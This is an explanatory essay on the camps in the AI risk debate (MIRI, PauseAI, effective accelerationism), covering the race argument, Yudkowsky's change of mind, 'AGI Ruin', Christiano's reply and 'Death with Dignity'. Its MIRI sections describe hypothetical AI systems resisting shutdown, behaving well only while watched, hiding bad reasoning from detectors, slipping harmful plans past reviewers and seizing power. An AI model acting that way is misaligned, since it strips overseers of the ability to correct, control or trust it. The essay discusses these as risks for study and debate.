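# MIRI, PauseAI and effective accelerationism: the camps in the AI risk debate

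## What the camps disagree about

The leading AI companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning an AI system that outperforms the best humans at nearly every mental task. Many people in the AI risk debate agree that the companies may succeed, but disagree about whether to stop them, steer them or speed them up.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, set out in 2000 to speed up AI development but later came to expect disaster from it. It now wants an open-ended international halt that governments would lift only once developers could build superintelligence safely. PauseAI, a campaign group that began in 2023, makes the case for stopping to the public. The pause in its name is a temporary stop to training more capable systems, with conditions for resuming. Adherents of effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement that began online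 in 2022 and bases its case partly on physics, want developers to build AI as fast as they can. Others take positions in between. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have signed a warning about the risk of extinction from AI but continue to build it. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, proposes speeding up defensive and decentralising technologies in preference to others, an approach he calls d/acc.

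People in all of these groups call themselves realistic and accuse their opponents of fatalism or denial. Whether the accusation is fair depends on what a group thinks people can change, and a group can be right about one question and wrong about another.

### Danger, feasibility and authority

People usually state how dangerous they think AI is as a p(doom), their own probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The figure is less informative than it seems. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, reports in *What is "p(doom)"?* that Lina Khan called herself an optimist and then put her p(doom) at about 15% when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission. In most fields, a 15% chance of catastrophe would be alarming. The same page reports a complaint that people who profess a high p(doom) are partly signalling which social group they belong to.

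People with a high p(doom) may still disagree about whether anyone can stop development. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* (2025), Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against building superintelligence, divided the people who worry about AI into those who would race to superintelligence safely and those who would not race. A commenter on the post described the camps differently, as one group that thinks it nearly impossible to stop the race and so works on making superintelligence safe, and another that thinks it nearly impossible to make superintelligence safe during a race and so works on stopping the race.

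The camps also disagree about who should decide. Tegmark wants binding safety standards like those of the US Food and Drug Administration, which keeps a medicine off the market until independent experts have approved it. He says the racing camp prefers voluntary commitments, which in practice leave the decision to the companies. He also promoted a 2025 public statement against superintelligence that made public support a condition for going ahead. Two commenters argued about that condition, not about how dangerous the technology is. One refused to sign because of it, pointing out that the public had once been wrong to oppose smallpox vaccination and seat belts. The other replied that humanity could have some collective say without holding a referendum.

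### How forum writers sort the camps

*Three camps in AI x-risk discussions*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts experts into "doomers", "worriers" and "dismissers", a scheme it calls very oversimplified. Doomers think catastrophe is almost certain, often putting the probability at 95% or more. They usually believe that intelligence has a core which a machine either has or lacks, so safety methods tested on today's systems will fail on systems that have it. Worriers' estimates range from below 0.1% to above 90%. Dismissers think the risk should play no part in policy, but for different reasons. Some think dangerous AI is far off, and others think society will have time to adapt, that safety will be easy, or that every proposed remedy is worse than the problem. A few think a machine takeover would not be bad.

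This scheme sorts people mainly by how likely they think catastrophe is, but those who worry about it still disagree on policy. Some want to push ahead with advanced AI because they see no other way to develop the tools for alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. Others call pushing ahead reckless.

The second typology comes from a post on the forum LessWrong, *The "public debate" about AI is confusing for the general public*, which sorts people into three sides by what they fear most. "Doomers" such as Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, fear the end of the world. "Boosters" such as the investor Marc Andreessen fear that panic and regulation will deprive humanity of AI's benefits. "Realists" fear what powerful people will do with AI. The researchers Timnit Gebru and Kate Crawford worry about the people who run large technology companies, while Klon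 Kitchen and Michael Lind worry about the leaders of America's foreign adversaries. On almost any question, two of the sides agree against the third. Doomers and boosters expect rapid progress, which realists doubt. Realists and boosters want less talk of extinction. Doomers and realists think the boosters play down real dangers.

In the 2023 Munk Debate, Yoshua Bengio and Tegmark argued that AI poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not, but for largely different reasons. LeCun saw the dangers as engineering problems that people would solve. Mitchell doubted that AI could pose such a threat in the near term and pointed to job losses and disinformation.

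Commenters found gaps in the scheme. One observed that Bengio worries about both extinction and concentrated power, which puts him on two sides. The same commenter said the scheme has no place for the heads of the big AI companies. He or she thought that Yudkowsky and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agree on how serious the danger is and differ mainly on how hard it is to prevent. The author conceded much of this.

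Another commenter objected that the word "realist" prejudges the issue in favour of the people it describes, and proposed "mundane-ist". The author kept "realist" as the least bad short word that would offend nobody. Other writers have claimed the word for quite different views. In *Parting Thoughts*, the last part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner rejects both the doomers and the e/accs as unserious and offers "AGI Realism" instead. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work as well as people can.) Its tenets are that superintelligence is a matter of national security, that America must lead, and that the dangers are real but manageable. *An AI Realist Manifesto* likewise claims to offer a third, more reasonable position between the doomers and the AI builders. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence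 before 2030, while Mitchell doubts that anything of the kind is near, so they can hardly both be realists. In this debate, a camp that calls itself realist is claiming that it alone sees what can and cannot be changed.

### Fatalism and the idle argument

In this debate, people use "fatalism" to mean the belief that an outcome will come whatever anyone does, so effort is pointless. Philosophers mostly mean the thesis that people are powerless to do anything other than what they actually do, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fatalism* separates from the everyday attitude of resignation. Craig (1998), in the Routledge encyclopedia's entry *Fatalism*, finds the view that human action has no influence on events barely coherent on its face and suspects that it only expresses resignation.

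Determinism is the thesis that earlier events, together with the laws of nature, fix every later event. It does not make effort pointless, because efforts are among the causes. *David Foster Wallace and the Challenge of Fatalism* (2019), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, says that determinism is a claim about causation, while fatalism makes no reference to it. The post adds that some determinists believe in free will, but no fatalist does.

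The idle argument of antiquity is the classic attempt to show that fate makes action futile. Suppose you are ill and fate has settled whether you will recover. The outcome will then be the same whether or not you call a doctor, so calling one is futile. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied in the third century BC that fate may have settled that you recover *because* you call the doctor. The Stanford Encyclopedia judges this reply exactly right, but adds that fatalism may still pose some other problem for the rationality of deliberation.

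The idle argument can also be made about AI. If AI is going to kill everyone, campaigning will not help, and if it is not, nobody needs to campaign, so campaigning is pointless. Chrysippus's reply applies here too, since if AI does not kill everyone, that may be because people campaigned. The same reply applies to the complacent claim that safety work is pointless because things will turn out well.

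Few people in the debate are fatalists who think extinction is inevitable and not worth trying to prevent. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?* lists this among the meanings of "doomer" and calls it an uncommon view of AI. MIRI's staff do not hold it. They think disaster is very likely *if* development continues, and they ask governments to stop development, which would make no sense if they thought the outcome was settled.

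### Technological determinism and the race argument

Some people do defend technological determinism, the view that human choices barely affect the order and timing in which technologies arrive. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, defend it without much qualification in *The future of AI is already written*. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Their evidence is that inventors often make the same discovery independently, as Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult did in 1886 with the process for smelting aluminium, and that societies with no contact, such as the Aztecs and the Spanish, arrived at similar institutions and techniques. They accept that countries have restricted nuclear power, but say this was possible only because coal and gas could replace it. They argue that attempts to forgo a technology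 fail when it gives a quick and overwhelming advantage, and that the only choice left is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to start it.

Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, answers Barnett and colleagues in *Technocalvinism*. He points out that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but never on carts, so a society can have a useful technique and not use it. He also calls the thesis unfalsifiable, because whenever people leave a technology undeveloped, its defenders can conclude that the advantage was not decisive. This is a fair objection unless someone rates the advantage beforehand. His main example of successful steering is the subsidies that made renewable energy competitive. This example is weaker because it shows people replacing one source of energy with another, which Barnett and colleagues had already granted is possible.

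Drago adds that anyone who truly thought a cause inevitable would not need to work for it, and Mechanize is hiring. Here he makes the idle argument himself. The company's founders can answer, as Chrysippus did, that automation may come through work such as theirs. But because they have claimed that others would do the work in any case, they can say this only about when automation arrives. The timing matters a good deal to their opponents, since a pause is a delay, and Barnett and colleagues concede that people may be able to delay or regulate a transformative technology. Even if every historical claim in their essay were true, the essay would count against a permanent ban and hardly at all against a ten-year stop.

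Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that the best-known disputes over where AI is heading are fundamentally philosophical. In their view, the parties are divided less by objective facts about the machines than by how they interpret the history of technology and what they expect of it. This describes the exchange between Drago and Mechanize well, but it fits the most common argument against a pause less well, because that argument depends on what particular people will do.

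This is the race argument, the claim that stopping is useless or harmful because a less careful rival will carry on. In the general form Tegmark gives, superintelligence is inevitable because of X, so it is better that our company or country builds it first. People fill in X with capitalism, China, a lack of regulation, or "Moloch", a nickname for competition that leaves every competitor worse off. The argument has the same structure as the idle argument: someone will build superintelligence whether or not we stop, so stopping is pointless.

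This argument concludes that we should hurry, whereas the idle argument concludes that we should do nothing. Its premise is also empirical, because it concerns the conduct of a rival with budgets, chips and officials that others can watch. That conduct may depend on ours, which is Chrysippus's point again. A government that races because it expects the other side to race might stop under an agreement it could verify, or it might cheat. The candidates for X also differ in this respect. A foreign government can negotiate, and a legislature can bind the firms under its jurisdiction. The lack of regulation is a poor candidate, because it is what campaigners for a pause are trying to end.

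Belief in the race argument usually rests on the view that whoever first creates sufficiently advanced AI will be able to neutralise any opponent's defences easily. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, calls this the dominance doctrine. They work at two London organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, the second of which campaigns against superintelligence. Aschenbrenner takes a similar view in *Situational Awareness*, where he says that liberty will not survive if China's leader gets AGI first, and that America therefore cannot simply pause. He opens the chapter with the physicist James Chadwick, who recalled realising in 1941 that the atomic bomb was inevitable because some country was bound to act on the idea. One country did, but the German project that Britain feared never produced a bomb, and the Soviet Union did not test one until 1949.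 A race is justified only if a particular rival will succeed soon, which is a much stronger premise than that someone eventually will.

One sceptic, a commenter who leans towards Tegmark's racing camp, complained that Yudkowsky asks for a treaty wider than any now in force but does not explain how diplomats would get one while Russia is fighting a major war in Europe and China is preparing to invade an American ally. A person can share this doubt about the treaty's chances without thinking AI is any safer.

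### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the doubt matters. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is p if development continues and h after a halt. No halt happens without a campaign, which succeeds with probability q and adds a risk c if it fails. A failed campaign could do harm by provoking a backlash or by pushing developers into secrecy. A commenter at OpenAI expected such secrecy from the prohibition that Tegmark favours.

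Without the campaign the risk is p. With it the risk is qh + (1 − q)(p + c). Subtracting the second from the first gives the amount by which the campaign lowers the risk:

q(p − h) − (1 − q)c

As long as a halt lowers the risk at all, this is positive when q exceeds c / (p − h + c). If p = 0.5, h = 0.1 and c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.02 / 0.42, or about 0.048, so the campaign is worth running if its chance of success is above roughly one in twenty.

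Suppose two people accept all three of those numbers, so both put p(doom) without a halt at 50%. One gives the campaign a 10% chance of success and calculates that it lowers the risk by 2.2 percentage points. The other gives it a 2% chance and calculates that it raises the risk by about 1.2 points. They can therefore disagree about whether to support the campaign even though they agree about the danger and both expect the campaign to fail.

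The other quantities move the threshold too, as these variations on the invented numbers show:

| Assumption | p | h | c | Campaign helps if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.048 |
| A careless rival carries on in spite of the halt | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| Failure drives much of the work into secrecy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| AI is fairly safe to begin with | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
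| A halt makes no difference to the risk | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 | no value of q is enough |

The idle argument and the race argument can both lead to the last row. A fatalist assumes that h equals p without checking. Someone who makes the race argument may also conclude that h equals p, or even that h is greater than p, but needs to justify this with an account of the rival.

An accelerationist would object that the formula leaves out the harm done by the halt itself. Barnett and colleagues expect full automation to bring cures that could lengthen billions of lives, and a halt would leave some people to die waiting for them. If b stands for that loss, on the same scale as the risk of catastrophe, the first term becomes q(p − h − b). In the fourth row of the table, even a halt that is certain to succeed does more harm than good if b is above 0.04. In the starting case b would have to exceed 0.4,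 so the strength of this objection depends heavily on p(doom).

The formula also treats q as fixed, although it depends in part on how many people join the campaign. If everyone who would welcome a halt stays at home because it seems hopeless, q falls towards zero and the forecast comes true. Optimism can't raise q as much as pessimism can lower it, because governments must agree to a halt and may refuse however many people march.

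## 2000 to 2022: MIRI moves from hastening AI to expecting disaster

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. Malo Bourgon, who became its chief executive in 2023, writes in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the founders wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that a mind more intelligent than ours would also be more moral.

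If that assumption is true, haste makes sense. A superintelligence would want what is good and would know better than anyone how to achieve it, so people would gain nothing by waiting. Yudkowsky gave up the assumption within about three years. He still believed that such a machine would be immensely powerful, but now saw that power as a danger.

### How Yudkowsky changed his mind

MIRI's fear of superintelligence did not grow out of a general distrust of technology. In *Raised in Technophilia*, one of a series of 2008 posts about his early views, Yudkowsky recalls his father saying that modern rules would have outlawed the car to protect the saddle industry. He grew up seeing history as a contest between the engineers who raised living standards and the people who opposed vaccination and steam engines, and he still held much of this view when he wrote the post. The post cites an estimate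 that slow drug approval by the US Food and Drug Administration prevents about 5,000 casualties a year and causes at least 20,000. Tegmark, by contrast, takes that agency as his model for regulating AI.

Yudkowsky's belief about morality came from his adolescence. In *My Childhood Death Spiral* he remembers people telling him that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, which he took for an excuse. Because he had worked out his own ethics by reasoning, and because nobody can explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee, he concluded that a superintelligence would be supremely moral. (In the dilemma, each of two people does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does.) The chimpanzee example shows that a mind needs intelligence to understand a moral problem, but a mind can understand one without caring about it, as a good swindler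 understands his victims' wishes. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* Yudkowsky says that his real error was to treat morality as mysterious.

Yudkowsky's first doubts came in 1997 or 1998, during a debate about molecular nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom. Other enthusiasts said defending against it would be easy. Yudkowsky thought attackers had held the advantage since 1945, and he noticed for the first time that humanity might not survive. He decided that people had to develop AI at full speed so that it would arrive before nanotechnology. This was a race argument, with a dangerous technology in place of a rival country, and it led to the plan he already had. He admits in *My Naturalistic Awakening* that in 2001 he was still finding new justifications for that plan.

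The institute's early documents show the change under way. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax filings for 2000 to 2006 gave its purpose as creating a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and in 2001 it published a long design for one. Yudkowsky was therefore planning precautions when he was only starting to admit he might need them. In *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age*, Yudkowsky and Ruby date the final step in the change to 2003.

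In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky describes a decisive moment when he realised that a well-intentioned project could follow the rules of science and be better than every competitor, yet still kill everyone. This answers his own race argument, because beating a worse project is pointless if yours is lethal too. He later said in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* that he had spent several years as an accelerationist. He wrote most of these recollections years after the events, as lessons in reasoning, so they are more reliable on why he changed his mind than on exactly when.

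### Why a clever machine need not be kind

MIRI's new position rested on two ideas. The first, the orthogonality thesis, is the claim that a mind with almost any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that lead to positions with a high score. If a programmer changes the scoring so that losing positions get the high scores, the same search will make the program just as good at losing.

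Yudkowsky came to think of any intelligent agent as having roughly two parts, one that predicts the results of each possible action and one that scores those results. With a different scoring rule, the same system would steer towards a different future. Some readers objected that not every mind divides so neatly, and modern AI systems have no separate place where a programmer can write in a goal. The objection does little to weaken Yudkowsky's case that intelligence doesn't guarantee morality, because that case requires only that a very capable mind with bad goals is possible. To predict disaster, he also has to show that developers are likely to build such a mind, which the possibility alone does not establish.

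The other idea, instrumental convergence, is that resources and self-preservation are useful for most goals. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that fetches coffee. It can't bring the coffee if it is switched off, so it has a reason to stop people from switching it off, even if it has no malice and nobody gave it a wish to survive. Money and electricity would also be useful to it. How far the machine would go depends on its abilities and its goal. A robot that doesn't know about its off switch won't defend it, and one that only wants to deliver a single cup by noon would gain little from vast resources. MIRI worries about systems that understand their situation and pursue goals that more resources would always help to achieve.

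### The research of the 2010s

From about 2006 to 2012 the institute mostly built an audience. Yudkowsky wrote the essays that led to the forum LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference on the future of technology. In 2013 it renamed itself MIRI and turned to what it calls foundational mathematical problems relevant to alignment. Its researchers wanted to describe on paper how a safe and highly capable agent would reason, not to improve existing AI systems, because they thought engineers can't reliably build something that nobody can describe.

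One problem was how to make an agent accept being switched off. For example, a robot might score 1 for delivering coffee and s for shutting down when somebody presses its off button. If s is less than 1, the robot gains by keeping people away from the button. If s is more than 1, it gains by pressing the button itself or frightening somebody into pressing it. If s is exactly 1, it has no reason to interfere, but it also has no reason to repair the button if it breaks. Yudkowsky reports in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down without trying to make them do so.

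Another problem was logical uncertainty. Standard probability theory describes a reasoner who already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs, but a real machine may know how to compute pi and still not know the trillionth digit. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published a method called logical induction for assigning sensible probabilities to unproved claims. They treated the probabilities as market prices and required that no trader with a feasible amount of computing could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. MIRI's 2018 series *Embedded Agency* dealt with the fact that an AI is part of the world it reasons about. Textbook models put the decision-maker outside the world, like a person playing a video game. But a real AI runs on hardware that it could alter, and it may have to decide whether to trust a successor smarter than itself.

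By 2017 MIRI's leaders thought that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and they added research directions that involved more engineering. From 2018 MIRI kept much of its work private by default, so outsiders could not judge it. In December 2020 Nate Soares, the executive director, wrote that the push begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Lack of money does not explain this, since MIRI received its largest grant up to then that year, $7.7 million over two years. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no way out through hard work alone.

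MIRI's failure is evidence that the problem is hard, but only a small group had been working on it. One reader of Bourgon's update guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever formed an original line of attack on alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The reader added that physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed that they did not need it, so a field can look stuck until somebody changes its concepts. This is a good reason to doubt that alignment is impossible. It is less of an answer to MIRI's main complaint, which was about time, because the physicists had no deadline.

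### The argument of "AGI Ruin"

Yudkowsky posted *AGI Ruin*, a list of 43 numbered points, on 5 June 2022. He would accept as a success a powerful AI that did one world-changing task with less than a fifty per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. He also denied that alignment is impossible in principle. He thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he claimed they would not work out its contents in time.

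He first argues that human ability is not a natural limit for AI, because DeepMind's AlphaZero program surpassed everything people had learned about Go after about a day of playing against itself. He then argues that a system far beyond human ability could find a way to kill everyone even if it started with only an internet connection. His example is a system that designs molecular machines and persuades someone to assemble the first of them.

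Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from the lack of second chances. Scientists usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again. Developers can experiment on weak AI systems as often as they like, but the first time they run one that can kill everyone, its goals must already be right.

They also have limited time. Suitable chips are everywhere and the methods keep improving, so Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He says an agreement among the leaders to hold back would only postpone this, unless hardware and software progress stopped worldwide. Building a weak, safe AI would not help either, because somebody else would build a strong one. He therefore concludes that the first group with a powerful AI must use it for a "pivotal act", one large action that prevents everyone else from building a dangerous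 system. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that developers use to train AI. He says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how capable the AI would have to be, and an AI that capable would already be dangerous.

In the longest part of the list, Yudkowsky argues that training won't make such a system safe. Developers have to train it in situations where its mistakes kill nobody, then hope that what it learned carries over to situations where mistakes would kill people. His main evidence that it won't carry over is human evolution. Natural selection shaped people only to leave descendants, yet they invented contraception once they became clever enough. He thinks this happened for a general reason: false beliefs keep getting corrected because they lead to failed predictions, but a goal that happens to fit only the training cases isn't corrected until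 the cases change. He therefore expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new situations further than its good behaviour will.

Checking the system would not solve the problem. Researchers can't read a plan in the huge tables of numbers that make up a neural network. If they train the system against a detector for bad thoughts, the training will partly produce better thoughts and partly produce bad ones that are harder to detect. They can't rely on the system's conduct either, because a deceptive AI can behave well while they are watching. And if the system proposes a plan they could not have made themselves, they may not be able to tell what the plan will do.

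Yudkowsky writes last about the people working on the problem. He says that most safety researchers choose problems where they can appear to succeed, that another billion dollars in funding would produce mostly noise, and that nobody has a plan.

Yudkowsky concedes that some of his analysis is mistaken, and his conclusion could survive a few errors. But he treats disaster as close to certain, which requires nearly every way of avoiding it to fail. Experiments on weaker systems must teach researchers too little, AI systems must give little help with alignment before they become dangerous, and governments must fail to stop development.

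### Christiano's reply

Paul Christiano, who then ran the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, took up each of these in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He began with 19 points of agreement. He thinks there is a good chance that AI systems will deliberately and permanently take power from humanity, and that this may happen as an abrupt coup. He thinks that once AI has a large effect on the world, it is more likely to take years than decades to transform the world beyond recognition, and may take only months. He also agrees that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial pressure won't force them to solve it.

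In the first of his 27 disagreements, Christiano accepts that developers must get the first critical try right, but he argues that they can learn a good deal from experiments beforehand. Researchers can build small models of alignment failures, produce and study deception in the laboratory, and set standards for interpreting networks, even if nobody can meet those standards yet. He thinks the danger is that companies will be free to ignore the results. He therefore expects the absence of second chances to make the institutional problem much harder but the scientific problem only somewhat harder.

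They also disagree about how suddenly AI will become dangerous. Yudkowsky expects sharp jumps in ability. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as ability rises, so that no system has to remain well behaved through one enormous jump. He thinks that before an AI could wipe out humanity with nanotechnology, earlier systems would have either killed people in more ordinary ways or greatly advanced human research. He expects AI to speed up work on alignment as well as capability, and thinks no single pivotal act is necessary. Some people who discussed *AGI Ruin* thought that most of the dispute depended on how suddenly AI would progress.

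Christiano thinks training AI is more like breeding animals than like natural selection, because developers choose what they train for. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and for accepting correction would quite likely be friendly across the present range of human behaviour, but that the method might well break down at abilities far beyond ours.

He also thinks that people could check an AI's proposals, since verifying work is much easier than producing it in almost every field. This is one of his weaker points, because reviewers have mostly checked research by colleagues who wanted their work to be right, while Yudkowsky is worried about an AI trying to get a harmful plan past them.

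Christiano says that MIRI's failure to find a formula for an agent that accepts shutdown is not much evidence that such an agent is unworkable. He doubts that MIRI could make significant progress on most of the problems that established fields routinely solve. He concludes that nobody yet knows how hard alignment is.

Christiano states most of these disagreements without arguing for them, so he has not shown that Yudkowsky is wrong. But Yudkowsky needs far stronger evidence, because he claims that catastrophe is nearly certain, while Christiano claims only a good chance of it. Yudkowsky relies mostly on abstract reasoning and a single historical case, human evolution. Christiano asked him to make predictions that would test his intuitions against other people's. One commenter had privately written a list of objections before reading Christiano's and found that the two lists largely matched.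 Yudkowsky asked in reply why anyone with such objections had kept them private.

### "Death with Dignity" and the log-odds of survival

On 1 April 2022, two months before *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky published a post announcing that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment and would not survive, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity. The date and the title were jokes, and at the end he plays with whether the rest is one too, but the position was serious. Bourgon later gave much the same advice as MIRI's view, saying it would be a mistake either to give up or to pile on optimistic assumptions.

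Yudkowsky gives "dignity" an exact meaning. He measures it by humanity's log-odds of survival. If p is the probability of survival, the odds are p / (1 − p), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that:

L = ln(p / (1 − p))

At p = 1% the odds are 1 to 99 and L, the log-odds, is about −4.60. At 2% the odds are 2 to 98 and L is about −3.89, an increase of about 0.70. At 50% the odds are even and L is 0, and at 51% L is about 0.04. Both moves add one percentage point, but the first raises L about eighteen times as much. Yudkowsky counts in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds, or 0.69 in natural logarithms.

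| Change in the chance of survival | Percentage points gained | Natural log-odds gained | Bits gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% to 0.02% | 0.01 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 0.70 | 1.01 |
| 33.9% to 50.6% | 16.7 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 50% to 51% | 1 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

He chose this scale because he pictures the probability of success as an S-shaped curve. Near the bottom, a lot of good work barely changes the probability, so people who look only at the probability will feel they have achieved nothing. On the log-odds scale the curve becomes a straight line, and the same work counts equally anywhere on it.

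The credits also add up. If the probability of survival is 0.1% and ten projects each double the odds, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to 1,024 to 999, a probability of about 51%. The first project adds only a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds nearly 17 points, but the last project's gain depends on the other nine. Yudkowsky raises this possibility and agrees that enough doublings would mean survival, but tells his readers not to count on it.

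Log-odds rise whenever probability rises, so from any one starting point the action that adds the most dignity is also the one that makes survival most likely. The scale does change how much a small improvement seems to be worth. Yudkowsky does not fully adopt it. He says that he worked hardest when survival looked about 50% likely, because effort raises the probability most there, and that he is now trying a little less hard. Someone who cared only about log-odds would work equally hard at any probability. He evidently still cares about the probability itself, and uses dignity to stay motivated when it is low.

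### The warning against desperate acts

Much of the post argues against deciding that anything is worth trying because the world is expected to end. The log-odds rule alone does not rule out that decision. Suppose the chance of survival is 1%. A dependable project would raise it to 2%, while a reckless one would be equally likely to raise it to 5% or lower it to 0.1%. The reckless project averages 2.55%, so it wins on probability and therefore on log-odds.

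Yudkowsky answers that reckless schemes are less likely to work than their inventors think. In a field this difficult and unfamiliar, he says, a plan that seems 40% likely to work has no real chance. He especially criticizes people who assume that their scheme will succeed because everyone is dead otherwise. They rarely stop at one convenient assumption. Someone who makes three, each with a 10% chance of being true, ends up with a plan for a world that has a one in a thousand chance of being the real one. Yudkowsky thinks that if humanity does survive, it will be through unexpected luck, and that the people able to use that luck will be those who kept looking at the world as it is.

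Christiano agrees with this and endorses maximising log-odds for the same reason. One commenter on his reply agreed only in part, arguing that researchers may reasonably concentrate on the easier cases if those are plausible. The two positions are compatible, because a researcher can prepare for a mild version of the problem without believing that the problem is mild.

Yudkowsky also tells people who share his fears not to panic in public or lie about how much hope there is, because liars can't expect others to trust them when cooperation suddenly becomes possible. He compares extreme schemes to robbing a bank for the poor, which looks good only to someone who counts the money and forgets the arrest, the damaged reputation and the loss of trust. He advises anyone who doesn't naturally notice such harms to stop calculating consequences and follow ordinary moral intuition. He also writes that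 he won't give up his own ethics only to fail anyway.

This restraint is sincere but conditional. Yudkowsky says that he would do something extreme and unethical only if it would save the world, and that no such act would. A reader who shares his view of the stakes but has more faith in their own plan could accept that condition and conclude that the plan meets it. Yudkowsky partly admits this when he says that he failed to teach some of his admirers what he knows. The pivotal act in *AGI Ruin* is also hard to reconcile with the warning. Christiano objected that a company strong enough to impose its will on every other developer could also impose a new world order, that governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence, and that Yudkowsky greatly underestimated how toxic such a plan is.

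### Whether this was fatalism

Many readers thought that Yudkowsky had given up. One commenter wrote that, whatever the odds, aiming to die with dignity was emotionally the same as giving up, and expected to fight less hard for dignity than for a wonderful future. The commenter suspected that other people were similar. Jeffrey Ladish made a milder objection in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022). (In card games, outs are the cards that could still turn a losing hand into a winning one.) He was willing to grant that people should maximise the log-odds of survival, but he found the phrase "die with dignity" depressing and doubted that it would help him do so. Other readers found Yudkowsky's post motivating. One said that the post, together with a report on failed alignment strategies, had finally convinced them to work on the problem. This part of the dispute is about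 what motivates people, which a few comments can't settle.

*MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* says that people who can't stay motivated by a goal they expect to miss can change their psychology, their beliefs or their goal. On this reading, Yudkowsky recommends that they change their goal from survival to raising the odds of survival, without changing their beliefs.

Yudkowsky calls survival unattainable, but he rejects the conclusion that effort is pointless. He asks himself whether dying with dignity means accepting death and giving up a hopeless fight, and answers that this could hardly improve the odds. Despite its resigned-sounding name, his rule gives credit only for actions that make survival more likely, so it would make no sense if actions made no difference.

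Yudkowsky was closer to fatalism about politics. In the same post he wrote that if DeepMind and Anthropic both stopped, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later. This is the premise of the race argument, though Yudkowsky did not conclude that anyone should hurry. He did treat the behaviour of companies and governments as nearly settled. Christiano agreed that governments would find it very hard to restrict powerful AI and that success would be historically unusual, but he still gave success a much higher probability than Yudkowsky gave survival overall.

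If Christiano was right about that, Yudkowsky's own rule favoured political action. Suppose that survival is 0.1% likely if development continues and 50% likely after a halt, and that a campaign has a 2% chance of achieving the halt and does no harm if it fails. The campaign raises the chance of survival to about 1.1%, a gain of roughly three and a half bits, where each bit is a doubling of the odds. According to Bourgon, MIRI had placed much more hope in a technical solution because the difficulties of an international agreement seemed so obvious. It changed its mind in 2023, the year Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium in *TIME* magazine.

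## 2022 to 2023: effective accelerationism and its argument from physics

In May 2022, a month after Yudkowsky's post about dying with dignity, four people writing under pseudonyms launched effective accelerationism (e/acc) in an online newsletter. One of them, who called himself Beff Jezos, announced it on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that several readers replied by asking what e/acc was, and that he later admitted the announcement was partly a joke. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and counts AI among the gravest dangers to humanity.

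The founders of effective accelerationism thought fear had taken hold of the technology industry and would stop it from producing anything worthwhile. They decided that the universe was moving towards more intelligence in any case and that people should help it along, whereas Yudkowsky had decided that a more intelligent mind need not be a kinder one.

### Nick Land's accelerationism

The second half of the name, "accelerationism", is older. In the 1990s the philosopher Nick Land led the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit, a group of staff and students at the University of Warwick. They drew on the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari's idea that the way past capitalism might be to speed it up. According to *The New World*, they were obsessed with *Blade Runner*, *The Terminator*, jungle music and William Gibson's novels.

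Land gave up on getting past capitalism. He described it as a feedback loop in which commerce and industry stimulate each other without limit, and he expected the loop to end in a "technocapital singularity", when machines would outthink people and human culture would dissolve. He did not present this as good for humans. The critic Benjamin Noys popularised the term "accelerationism" in 2010, in a book attacking the idea. Left-wing writers then adopted it for a plan to turn capitalist technology against capitalism, while Land moved to the right and argued for states run by chief executives. Violent white supremacists also use the word for a separate idea, trying to hasten social collapse.

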